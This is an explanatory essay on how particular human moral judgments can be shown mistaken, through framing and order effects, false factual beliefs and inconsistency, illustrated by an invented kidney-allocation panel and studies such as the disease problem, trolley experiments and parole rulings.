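# Finding mistakes in human moral judgments from their causes and inconsistencies

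## What it means to say that one moral judgment is mistaken

A moral judgment is a verdict that an act, policy or choice is right, wrong, permissible, required, or better than another. People disagree about such verdicts, and they disagree at least as much about the general theories that might settle them. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore look for mistakes by examining what caused a judgment, which factual beliefs it rests on, and whether it fits the same person's other judgments. A few of them hope to discredit morality as a whole this way. Others look only for mistakes in particular judgments, and people can use their results without first deciding which moral theory is true.

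In an invented case, a hospital panel has one donor kidney and several patients who need it. (Researchers have studied how people make such choices.) One member reads the files and votes against giving the kidney to a 62-year-old man with diabetes. She thinks it would be wrong to give it to him while others wait. A colleague who disagrees could argue from a theory of fair allocation, but he could also object in other ways.

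He might find that her answer depends on the order of the questions. The chair asked her about a younger candidate first and this man second, and she would have voted yes if the chair had reversed the order. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgment that comes from the wording or order of a case rather than the case itself. Or he might find that she believes diabetic patients of this age seldom live two years after a transplant, when the hospital's records show that most live for eight. Or he might remember that last spring, when the other candidates were much the same, she voted to give a kidney to a woman whose file matches the man's on everything the member considers important.

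Any of these would be awkward for her to hear, but even after hearing all of them she could still be right about the man. They point to a local error, meaning a mistake in a particular judgment or narrow class of judgments rather than a failure of moral judgment as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes researchers who use findings about order and framing to discount moral intuitions as evidence, and others who use the same kind of finding to sort reliable intuitions from unreliable ones, which is the use that matters here.

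### False, unjustified, unreliable

Calling the panel member's judgment "mistaken" can mean several things. Her judgment is false if the man ought to get the kidney after all, and unjustified if her grounds for it are bad. It may also come from an unreliable process. In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu measures a process's reliability by its truth ratio, the proportion of true beliefs among all the beliefs it generates.

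Whether a judgment is justified does not determine whether it is true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a person who flips a coin to decide whether to believe something. The belief is plainly unjustified, but it may well be true. Conversely, a conscientious panel member who trusts a forged laboratory report can be justified in reaching a false verdict. Even a process with a truth ratio of 0.95 produces one false belief in twenty.

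A claim of unreliability also has to specify which process is unreliable. The panel member's process can be described as using moral intuition, as comparing two patients, or as comparing an older patient with a younger one whose file she had just put down. All three descriptions are accurate, but their truth ratios may differ a lot. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Sinhababu favours grouping judgments by the causal mechanism they share and treating the conditions as settings of that mechanism. Eyesight, for example, is a single process that works well in daylight and badly in the dark. On this approach, the complaint against the panel member would be that her comparisons go wrong when the files come in a particular order, which would not count against her judgments under other conditions.

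Arguments often move quickly from one of these findings to another. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* summarises an argument by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that does so explicitly. He starts from the observation that moral beliefs are sometimes biased, respond to irrelevant factors and provoke a good deal of disagreement, and infers that many of them are false. He then argues that anyone who has no reason to think that some of their own moral beliefs were reliably formed is not justified in holding them. Each step needs its own support. A biased judgment can be true by luck, so bias alone does not show that a judgment is false. And the panel member can conclude little about her own verdict from a high rate of error among people in general until somebody shows that it belongs with the mistaken ones.

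Inconsistency is the strongest link between the findings. If a process yields the verdict that a patient ought to get the kidney and also that the same patient, in the same circumstances, ought not to, at least one of those verdicts is false. As Sinhababu notes, we can know this without knowing which one is false, and a process that produced only such pairs would be no more reliable than a coin toss. So the order effect shows that there is a false verdict, provided that reversing the files would have reversed hers. The false verdict might be the "yes" she would have given rather than the "no" she gave.

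### Debunking and refuting

Debunking a belief means removing its justification by showing that it has a bad basis. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) uses this sense, which has become standard in this literature and is narrower than the ordinary one, in which debunking astrology means proving it wrong. A debunked belief may still be true, whereas refuting a belief means showing that it is false. Selective debunking targets some moral judgments but not others.

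*Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) gives an everyday example of how someone can lose the reason for a belief without learning that the belief is false. Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he learns that Alice gives everyone an A. He has lost his reason for thinking Bob is a good student, but he has learned nothing bad about Bob. Epistemologists call such information an undercutting defeater, and they call evidence that a belief is false a rebutting defeater.

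Bourget and Mendelovici turn this into a probabilistic test. A justification J for a belief P loses its force when the person learns that J is no more likely to be true if P is true than if P is false. The odds form of Bayes' theorem makes the effect easy to see:

$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid J)}{\Pr(\neg P \mid J)} = \frac{\Pr(J \mid P)}{\Pr(J \mid \neg P)} \times \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(\neg P)}$$

Suppose the member starts at even odds that the panel should deny the man the kidney, and on reading his file she feels that it should. If she would have that reaction 80 percent of the time when denial is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong, the reaction doubles the odds to two to one, a probability of two thirds. Then she learns that with the files in that order she would have had the reaction 80 percent of the time either way. The reaction is therefore no evidence about whether denial is right,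 and she returns to even odds. It would move her towards granting the kidney only if it were more common when denial is wrong than when it is right.

If the order of the files only lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5, her reaction is still some evidence, though weaker. This is why Kumar and May insist that a debunker must show that the bad influence is a main basis of the belief. A minor influence reduces the belief's justification but doesn't remove it.

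Philosophers disagree about how much the cause of a belief matters in itself. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. He argues that even if this is true, it would be absurd to reject the ideas on that ground alone, because Marx gave reasons for them that critics have to answer. Kahane thinks a causal explanation debunks a belief only when it leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth, and that it matters most when people have only intuition left to support the belief. Bourget and Mendelovici go further. They imagine that a random cosmic event gives Gabby an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and that she later sees many red Gala apples. They hold that this experience justifies her belief, even though it plays no part in causing or sustaining it.

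The practical lesson for the panel member is much the same on either account. Suppose a surgeon's report in the file shows that the operation would probably kill this man. Then there is a good case for denial even if the order effect completely explains her vote. Her colleague ought to look for such grounds before he rejects the verdict. Where there are none, the proper response to a debunked belief is to withhold judgment, as Kumar and May say. This is uncomfortable for a panel because the kidney will not stay usable for long, so the members have to decide on whatever other evidence they have.

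### The form of the argument

All the challenges to her vote share a structure. Kumar and May set out the general version as follows:

1. Some class of moral beliefs rests mainly on a process. (empirical premise)
2. That process is defective as a way of forming such beliefs. (normative premise)
3. So the beliefs are unjustified.

They think this version works badly for large classes of belief, because the causes of those beliefs are too many and too varied. They prefer a version that applies to pairs of judgments. If someone reaches different verdicts on two similar cases mainly because of one difference between the cases, and that difference is morally irrelevant, then at least one of that person's verdicts is unjustified. A factor is morally irrelevant here if it can change a judgment but makes no difference to what is right.

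Kumar and May illustrate this with a study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of judges who granted roughly 65 percent of parole applications after a meal and close to none just before one. They say the data, taken at face value, fit equally well with hungry judges being too harsh, as commentators tend to conclude, and with fed judges being too lenient. They add that a single study could not support the empirical premise anyway.

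Applied to the kidney vote, with the normative premise stretched slightly to cover bad grounds as well as bad causes, the form gives this:

| Diagnosis | Empirical premise | Normative premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant factor | File order explains why she voted no | File order makes no difference to who ought to get the kidney | Her reaction to the file does not justify the verdict |
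| False factual belief | Her verdict rests on a false belief about survival | A false belief gives a verdict no real support | The verdict needs other grounds |
| Inconsistency | She denied this man and approved a woman with a matching file | The two patients do not differ in any way that matters morally | She is not justified in holding both verdicts |

The normative premise keeps these arguments from the fallacy of deducing what ought to be from what is. An experiment can show that file order changed the vote, but not that file order is irrelevant to a patient's claim. Kumar and May infer that a debunking argument succeeds only to the extent that its normative premise is more plausible than the judgment it challenges. The argument from file order does well because almost everyone is at least as sure that the order is irrelevant as that this man should go without. An argument with a contentious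 normative premise might do very badly against a judgment that people hold with great confidence.

So it makes sense to ask how much moral content each diagnosis has in its normative premise, and where that content comes from. The diagnosis that the member relied on a false survival rate needs the least. The rule that falsehoods do not support conclusions applies to beliefs in general, and the colleague can take the rest of the premise from the member herself, who treated survival as important. Sinhababu makes a related point about two people who share a moral theory but disagree about whether a treatment is safe. One of them has made a mistake, and it counts against whatever produced the belief about safety rather than against their moral thinking.

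A charge of inconsistency also depends on a moral judgment, even though treating like cases alike sounds like logic. No two patients are alike in every way, so calling their files matching assumes that the differences don't matter morally. The woman from last spring may have had three small children, or red hair, and people disagree about whether the children should count. The premise about file order has some moral content too, though it is thin. It is a second-order judgment, about which factors ought to affect moral verdicts rather than about a particular case. Some critics argue that every such premise depends on further moral judgments that need checking in turn, a regress that Yeo tries to stop in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*.

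### What a mistake is a mistake about

Calling a moral judgment mistaken may seem to require that moral facts exist. Moral realists think they do exist. For a realist, the panel member is mistaken if there is a fact about who ought to get the kidney and her verdict conflicts with it.

Many anti-realists, who hold that moral truths depend in some way on human attitudes, can say nearly the same. Kumar and May claim that any plausible account of morality leaves room for error and groundless belief. The simplest way to see how is to imagine the panel member with her faults corrected, so that she knows the true survival rates, has noticed last spring's vote, and has read the files in both orders. If she would then give up her verdict, it was mistaken by a standard she already accepts, and anti-realists can say so without appealing to moral facts that hold independently of her.

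Kahane raises a difficulty for this. He says that debunking arguments that appeal to evolution seem to presuppose that evaluative truth is independent of our attitudes. If our deepest concerns are what make things valuable, they have no independent truth to track, so a strange origin cannot make them mistaken. That seems right about a person's deepest concerns, but a vote that flips with the order of the files is not one of them, and it conflicts with what the member cares about. Realists can still say that a person is wrong if she reflects fully, finds no conflict among her attitudes, and sincerely thinks that whoever comes up first should win. An anti-realist whose only standard is that person's own improved reflection has no basis for saying so. Error theorists, who hold that all moral beliefs are false, disagree even about the kidney vote, since on their view it is no more mistaken than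 any other.

The best-known account of improved reflection is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting case judgments and principles to each other until they fit. John Rawls proposed it as a method for moral philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant one. Rawls starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The panel member might begin with her vote and with the principle that kidneys should go where they add the most years of life. She then learns that the man would gain eight years and the younger candidate, who has another illness, only five. She can give up the vote or amend the principle, perhaps to favour people who have lived fewer years. If she amends it, she has to see what the new principle implies about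 last spring's patient. In the wide form that Rawls endorsed, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant scientific findings. Realists can treat the result as evidence of moral truth, though Rawls claimed less for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the method, its defenders mostly decline to screen out inconsistent or factually mistaken judgments in advance, because they want to decide what counts as a defect with all the relevant theory in view. The three diagnoses therefore serve as reasons to revise a judgment during the process. Thinking harder is not always enough to reach a diagnosis. The same entry cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers showed order and framing effects that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced. The panel member could likewise reflect at length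 without suspecting that the order of the files had affected her judgment, so someone has to compare judgments made with the files in different orders and tell her the result.

She is an example of a learner, meaning a person or machine that tries to find out what is right and has human moral judgments among its evidence. Other examples are a new colleague who studies the panel's old decisions and a computer model whose training data include those decisions as labels (recorded human judgments). The difference between debunking and refuting matters especially to learners. If a learner discovers that file order produced the vote against the man, it has reason to give that vote less weight, perhaps none, but the discovery does not support changing the record from "deny" to "grant". Even to discount the vote, the learner must already be justified in thinking that file order is irrelevant. A list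 of past votes, all cast with the files in one order or another, does not establish that.

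## Testing whether an irrelevant factor moved a judgment

An experiment can show whether the order of the files changes votes like the panel member's, though neither her memory nor her voting record can show whether it changed her own. A researcher recruits 200 doctors and randomly assigns each to read the 62-year-old man's file either before or after the younger candidate's. She varies only the order and leaves every word of the man's file unchanged. All the doctors then answer whether the panel should give him the kidney. Suppose 80 percent say yes when they read his file first, and 60 percent when they read it second.

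Doctors differ in age, temper and how well they slept, and any of these might affect an answer. Random assignment leaves to chance how these differences are divided between the groups. With a hundred doctors in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points or more in only about two of every thousand such experiments, so the researcher can conclude that order changed some answers.

In their parole study, Shai Danziger and colleagues analysed rulings that judges had already made, and nobody had randomly assigned prisoners to hearings before or after a meal. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often anyway, tended to come up at the end of a session. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner added, from simulations, that part of the steep drop in parole grants just before meals would appear if judges merely avoided starting long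 cases before a break, because rulings in a prisoner's favour take longer. Meals may still have some effect on rulings, but the size of the drop is not a measure of it.

### Different people, or the same people twice

The doctors' experiment compares two groups, so it shows that the order changed some answers but can't show which doctors were affected. It may be that 20 percent of doctors would switch from yes to no when his file comes second, and none would switch the other way. But the percentages would be the same if 40 percent switched from yes to no and 20 percent from no to yes, in which case the order would change the answers of most doctors.

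Asking the same people about both versions reveals such hidden changes. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2019) did this with 204 people and two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. In one version the agent diverts the trolley by pushing a button, and in the other she pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Participants said whether the one person's death counted against acting. About 71 percent agreed in the button version and 78 percent in the bridge version, a gap of about 7 points. Yet 17 percent of participants gave inconsistent answers across the two versions, and most of these changes cancelled out in the totals.

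Asking the same people about both versions of a case can hide an effect, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Seeing two cases together can also change how people judge them. *Moral preference reversals* reports that people who judged cases separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few, but that this ranking reversed when people judged the two side by side.

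Some people change their answers even when nothing relevant in the case has changed. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six trolley-type dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. On average, 14 percent of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. When a third round followed, only about 16 percent of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma. So if 17 percent of people answer two versions of a case differently, some of that may be ordinary wavering, and a researcher needs a control group that sees the same version twice. Comparing two groups that each see only one version largely avoids the problem, since wavering should affect both groups alike.

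Many experiments ask for a rating rather than a yes or no, which makes it easy to overstate a factor's effect. On a 100-point scale where 0 means clearly permissible and 100 means clearly wrong, a person who answers 80 for one wording and 65 for the other has moved 15 points but still thinks the act is wrong. Someone who goes from 55 to 40 has moved just as far but has changed sides. An average shift of 15 points doesn't show how many people changed sides. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, which used a seven-point scale, 49 percent of ratings changed, more than three times the share that crossed the midpoint.

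A shift in a judgment may matter even if it doesn't change the verdict. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even if framing seldom changes which intuitions people have, its effect on the strength of those intuitions needs to be taken into account. That effect would clearly matter on a panel that allocates kidneys, because the members have to weigh one patient's claim against another's.

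### How much error a reversal implies

Take a doctor who would say yes with the man's file first and no with it second. If order is irrelevant to his claim, she is wrong in one of the two versions. A doctor who would answer alike both times may be right twice or wrong twice, and the comparison gives no reason to charge her with any error. So if a fraction $f$ of doctors would reverse, the error rate averaged over the two versions has a floor:

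$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; f \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-f)\cdot 0 \;=\; \frac{f}{2}$$

An experiment with two groups gives only a lower bound on $f$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who say yes in each version, then $f \ge |p_A - p_B|$. With shares of 80 and 60 percent, at least 20 percent of doctors would reverse their answer, so the average error is at least 10 percent.

This derivation assumes that the two versions are morally equivalent, that exactly one of the two answers is correct for each doctor, and that both versions count equally in the average. It also ignores the margin of error in a real sample. The equal weighting matters in practice because, if real panels nearly always read files in one order, all the errors might occur in the other. The derivation allows the correct answer to differ between doctors, so an anti-realist who measures each doctor against her own improved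 reflection can accept it too.

Suppose one answer is right for everyone. If that answer is yes, 20 percent of the doctors are wrong in one version and 40 percent in the other, an average of 30 percent. If it is no, the average is 70 percent. In either case, at least 30 percent of the answers are wrong. This larger figure comes mostly from doctors disagreeing with one another, not from the order of the files. It would still be 30 percent if 70 percent had said yes in both orders. Both figures are minimums, because people may all be wrong even if no rewording changes their answers.

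### Wording, order and smell

The best-known wording experiment is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent favoured the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain one became "400 people will die", and only 22 percent favoured it. If the descriptions are equivalent, the wording alone would have changed the choice of at least half of the people. Some critics doubt that such descriptions convey the same information. A reader might, for example, take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

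McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with nearly 50,000 participants, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. In experiments that compared separate groups, describing outcomes positively or negatively moved judgments by half a standard deviation on average ($d = 0.50$). But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, as happens when journals prefer striking findings. After they adjusted for the missing studies, the average fell to 0.22, which psychologists conventionally call small. The average also largely reflects one puzzle, the disease problem. In one of their comparisons, 207 of the 243 results came from that problem or a variant of it.

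Order effects appear in some cases but not others. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, tabulated in Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), 94 percent of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they read that case first, but only 78 percent did after reading about the man on the footbridge. Their verdicts on pushing the man hardly changed, at 46 and 48 percent. Mihailov's *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* describes an explanation based on the causal structure of the cases. In the pushing case, the victim's death is a step in the rescue. Diverting the trolley has two separate results, one good and one bad, and an earlier case can draw attention to one of them. If that is right, the order effect reflects which verdicts are easy to change, and a learner has less reason to discount the verdict on pushing than the verdict on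 diverting.

The evidence that a person's surroundings influence their moral judgments is weaker. Several well-known experiments reported that a bad smell or another source of disgust made people judge unrelated acts more harshly. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 such experiments in 2015, they found a very small effect ($d = 0.11$), which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) similarly doubts a report that the smell of disinfectant swayed philosophers, because priming experiments of that type have generally not held up. A diagnosis that cites disgust or smell therefore tends to fail on its empirical premise, regardless of whether smells are morally relevant.

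### Whether intuitions need independent confirmation

In 2008 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they need to confirm those intuitions by inference from something else.
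2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Many circumstances produce framing effects.
4. People ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances people need to confirm their intuitions.

If the conclusion is right, the panel member would have to give a reason for denying the man the kidney, such as survival figures, though an intuitionist might let her rely on her sense that he should not have it.

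Demaree-Cotton objects to step 2. She argues that framing makes a judgment unreliable only if it is likely enough to determine the verdict. To estimate that likelihood, she calculated the difference between the percentages of people who gave a verdict under each framing. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the average difference was about 20 percentage points, which she takes to mean that a person's judgment had an 80 percent chance of staying the same under the other framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45 percent probability of error as an example of one that is clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent is probably enough for a judgment to count as justified until someone gives a specific reason against it. She also expects everyday convictions to be more stable than verdicts about runaway trolleys.

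Her 80 percent is the largest share of people whose judgments could have stayed the same, because the difference between two groups gives only the smallest share whose judgments would have changed. McDonald and colleagues make a related objection, that a difference between groups does not give the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, likewise argue that comparisons between groups cannot, on their own, establish the extent of framing effects. A judgment that stays the same under both frames can also still be wrong.

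The size of the problem depends a lot on the error bound. The table shows this for the doctors and for some published results. The last row comes from an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues with only 25 people in each order.

| Judgment | Share who made it in each version | Least average error, from reversals | Least average error, if one answer is right for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the man the kidney (invented) | 80% / 60% | 10% | 30% |
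| The same, with no order effect (invented) | 70% / 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Favour the certain programme (disease problem) | 72% / 22% | 25% | 47% |
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94% / 78% | 8% | 14% |
| The agent should not turn the trolley (Wiegmann and colleagues) | 32% / 72% | 20% | 48% |

Reversals alone would prove a 45 percent error rate only if at least 90 percent of people reversed, and none of these experiments comes close to establishing that. Two figures in the last column exceed 45 percent, but much of that error comes from disagreement between people, and an intuitionist could reply that this restates the old argument from moral disagreement in percentages. On the evidence from framing alone, Demaree-Cotton seems right that Sinnott-Armstrong had not shown error rates as high as the one in his own example.

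He also answers by lowering the threshold. He and his coauthors, McDonald and colleagues, argue that how much unreliability is too much depends on how bad a mistake would be, which makes the threshold itself a normative question. An error rate that hardly matters in a thought experiment may be intolerable on a panel that decides who gets a kidney. In an earlier exchange, Joshua May argued that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) replied in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing would be a problem even if his estimates were correct.

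How the unreliability is spread across people also matters. A 20 percent chance of reversal could mean that everyone wavers on one judgment in five, or that a fifth of people always follow the frame and the rest never do. Demaree-Cotton admits that the second might feel more worrying. People outside a laboratory also meet more than one frame at a time. If three frames each had an independent 20 percent chance of determining a verdict, the chance that none of them did would be $0.8^3$, or about 51 percent. She knew of no experiments on how frames combine.

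The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake offers some intuitionists a reply to the argument. He suggests that verdicts on whole cases may shift while judgments about what counts for or against an act stay the same. People unsure whether to divert the trolley should still agree that killing someone counts against it. Andow tested this by changing the agent from "Abigail" to "you" and found no effect on such judgments. However, about a quarter of his participants did not agree that the bystander's death counted against acting, which is awkward for anyone who calls that principle self-evident. It is also awkward for a learner, because the normative premise that a factor is irrelevant is itself a judgment about what counts for or against an act.

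### Whether philosophers do better

Defenders of intuition have also said that researchers tested the wrong people. According to this expertise defence, order and wording may sway students and online volunteers, but philosophy relies on the intuitions of trained philosophers, who should resist these effects.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested the defence under conditions that favoured it. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged two trolley cases in random order, then two problems modelled on the disease problem. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Most philosophers would recognise these puzzles and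 could guess what would follow, but they were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Neither reflection nor self-reported familiarity with the puzzles or a stable prior opinion made them less susceptible.

In an earlier study, from 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had participants judge a series of cases and then asked whether they accepted the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among the philosophers, 62 percent accepted it when they had seen the side-effect cases first, and 46 percent when they had seen the other cases first. A philosopher who cited the principle to support her verdicts would therefore not be confirming them independently, because the order of the cases had influenced both. They call the evidence that order affects which principles people accept tentative, and philosophers showed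 no such effect for a principle about acts and omissions.

Horvath distinguishes two versions of the expertise defence. Philosophers might judge cases far better than other people, as chess masters judge positions, or they might only be harder to distract with irrelevant factors. He finds little evidence of such mastery, because philosophers and laypeople mostly give similar verdicts on the cases researchers have tried. To test resistance to distraction, he and Alex Wiegmann compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, their guest post about the study on Daily Nous, describes one case in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a single fisherman, and the question mentions either the people saved or the people killed. Some of the biases also affected the ethicists, though sometimes slightly less than they affected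 laypeople.

Horvath also says that his larger experiment with Wiegmann did not bear out an earlier study, which had reported that philosophers' verdicts changed depending on whether a case described the agent as "you" or as someone else. Although this removes one piece of evidence against philosophers, he still rejects the expertise defence, partly because moral philosophers cannot check their verdicts on cases the way chess players can check their moves. Chess players improve over thousands of positions because a stronger player or a computer can soon tell them which moves were bad. Without comparable feedback, even long practice may not teach philosophers which verdicts to distrust.

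## How a factor is shown to be morally irrelevant

To show that the doctors were wrong to respond to file order, we need a moral argument as well as an experiment. Such an argument is easy to give for some factors and hard for others, depending on how much someone must already know about morality to accept that the factor should not count.

### From wording to distance

Showing that a factor is morally irrelevant takes the fewest moral assumptions when two versions describe the same case. In the disease problem, anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can work out that saving 200 means losing 400. The only moral assumption needed is that a single case can't deserve two opposite verdicts, and even a new member of the kidney panel could rely on that.

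She would have difficulty telling whether people read the two versions alike. Even small ambiguities can matter. Andow had found that about a quarter of his participants denied that a bystander's death counted against acting. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some of them thought the question was whether the act was wrong overall. When he reran two of the experiments with wording that ruled out this reading, about 90 percent agreed that the death counted against acting, roughly the same share as could solve a simple puzzle about the heights of three people.

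Hunger and background smells affect the person judging but are not part of the case being judged. Whether a prisoner should get parole depends on such things as what he did and what he is likely to do next, so the judge's hunger is irrelevant. This assumes something about parole, but the assumption follows from almost any moral theory. The state of the person judging is sometimes relevant, as when a tired surgeon is considering whether she should operate tonight. A feeling can also carry information. Kumar and May distinguish disgust at an unrelated smell, which is no guide to whether an act is wrong, from disgust at the act itself, which may be a response to something that matters.

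Race is a fact about the people in the case, and a moral theory could in principle count it, as some societies' moral codes have. The best support for ignoring it is usually that the person judging thinks it shouldn't count. If the panel member says that a patient's race should make no difference, and an experiment shows that it affects her votes, her colleague can criticise those votes using only what she already accepts. He would need another argument against a member who sincerely thought that race should count. Wide agreement that race is irrelevant doesn't guarantee that it is, because whole societies have agreed that it matters.

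Distance is also a fact about the case, but people disagree about whether it matters in itself. Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning nearby and a child starving abroad depends on the answer. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, suggests imagining that a friend calls for moral advice and considering which facts you would need to ask about. Königs (2022) points out in *Problems for Moral Debunkers* that the test works for any factor. If your friend asks whether he must help a stranger in danger, you might ask how far away the stranger is, but perhaps only to find out whether help could arrive in time. If he says it could, you may no longer care about the distance. Someone who thinks that people owe more to their neighbours would still care, however, and the test gives her no reason to change her mind.

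### The victim's ethnicity

Race affects some people's moral judgments even though they say it should not. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) begins with a survey that asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm someone for the greater good. Most students (87 percent) said that race should not count, and the same share said this about nationality, but only 51 percent said it about health and 38 percent about age. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ. Some of the 13 percent who said that race should count may have answered carelessly, since 8 percent said that the victim's day and month of birth should count.

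The first experiment used a trolley case in which someone throws a large man in front of the trolley to save 100 people. Half of the 88 students read that the man was called Tyrone Payton and that the 100 people belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The others read about Chip Ellsworth III and the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested the men's race without stating it. Students rated the act and some general statements, such as that we should never violate core principles like not killing innocent people. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their consequences. Liberal students scored higher when the victim was Chip than when he was Tyrone, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference.

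The first experiment varied the orchestras as well as the victims, so the researchers ran a second in which only the victim's name changed. 176 students and members of the public judged whether to throw a fatally injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat, and liberals again favoured the sacrifice more when he was named Chip. When the researchers asked the members of the public whether they would have answered differently had the man been of another race, 92 percent said no.

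In both experiments, the evidence for a difference between liberals and conservatives was only moderately strong ($p = 0.03$), so the effect may be smaller than it looks. The experiments also don't show whether liberals were too willing to sacrifice Chip or too reluctant to sacrifice Tyrone. But a liberal participant who agrees that race should not count can't defend treating the two men differently if race caused the difference.

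### The same factor under another name

Someone accused of responding to a morally irrelevant factor might reply that she was responding to something else. Kumar and May discuss people who accept affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones. A critic could say that they are responding to skin colour, which sounds irrelevant. It might be more accurate to say that they are responding to a history of mistreatment, or to the discrimination that applicants are likely to face, and either may well be morally relevant. Kumar and May conclude that a debunker has to describe the factor correctly, and as the person making the judgment sees it.

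They find the same problem in Singer's claim that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only became possible two hundred years ago. The claim sounds right in the abstract, but a difference in date can come with a difference that many people think is important. For example, the ancient way might be refusing to share scarce food, and the modern one an advanced form of torture.

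Uhlmann and colleagues tested whether liberals were deliberately allowing for past injustice. They gave 38 students both trolley cases, one after the other. Anyone who believed past injustice gave Tyrone a stronger claim to be spared should have scored the two cases differently. Instead, 24 students gave both cases the same score, and the others changed theirs only slightly. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to sacrifice either man than liberals who read about Chip first. All 38 students also wrote that race should not be a factor.

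This is fairly good evidence that the students did not endorse the difference, though some may have repeated their first answer just to look consistent. It is weaker evidence that the first name affected them. The published test has 68 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating error), which is too many for a comparison between 38 people. The analysis seems to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

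The objection is stronger against another of their experiments, in which 144 students read about an attack in the Iraq war that unintentionally killed civilians. Conservatives were more accepting of the attack when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans. But the attackers also differed, since American troops killed the Iraqi civilians and Iraqi insurgents killed the American ones. A conservative could say she cared about which side had the better cause, and many people who think nationality is irrelevant would agree that the cause matters.

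A new description of the factor can defend a judgment only if it identifies what actually moved the person. Researchers can check this by varying race and a history of mistreatment separately, for instance by describing a white victim whose family had suffered generations of persecution. The factor also has to matter to the question being judged. A history of mistreatment may be a good reason to prefer one university applicant to another, but it is much less obviously a reason to throw one man off a lifeboat rather than another.

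### Influences that are not reasons

Suppose an experiment shows that the panel member is more likely to approve a patient whose file includes a photograph, though she agrees that photographs are irrelevant. Photographs make her read files more carefully. In one file with a photograph, she noticed that the patient was the only carer for a disabled son, and she approved him for that reason. The photograph influenced her vote, but she didn't treat it as a reason to approve him.

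In *The Normative Significance of Cognitive Science Reconsidered*, Locke (2020) argues that Greene's experiments show at most that some moral judgments are sensitive to factors we consider irrelevant, and that this alone does not undermine them. Locke says a judgment, and any moral theory built on it, would be undermined if cognitive science showed that people treat a factor as a reason when they form the judgment, and we had independent grounds for thinking that factor irrelevant.

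He is right that sensitivity alone isn't enough, as the photograph shows. But an influence can ruin a judgment without serving as a reason for it. No judge treats her own hunger as a reason to keep a man in prison. If hunger still made her refuse parole whether or not the prisoner deserved it, her refusal would be no evidence that he didn't deserve it. Under Bourget and Mendelovici's test, it doesn't matter whether the cause was a bad reason or not a reason at all.

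If the member would have rejected the same patient without a photograph, one of the two verdicts is still mistaken. It is probably the rejection, because she would have made it without noticing the son. So her colleague should ask her to read files without photographs just as carefully, rather than discount every vote in which a photograph played a part.

### Whether general judgments already outrank verdicts on cases

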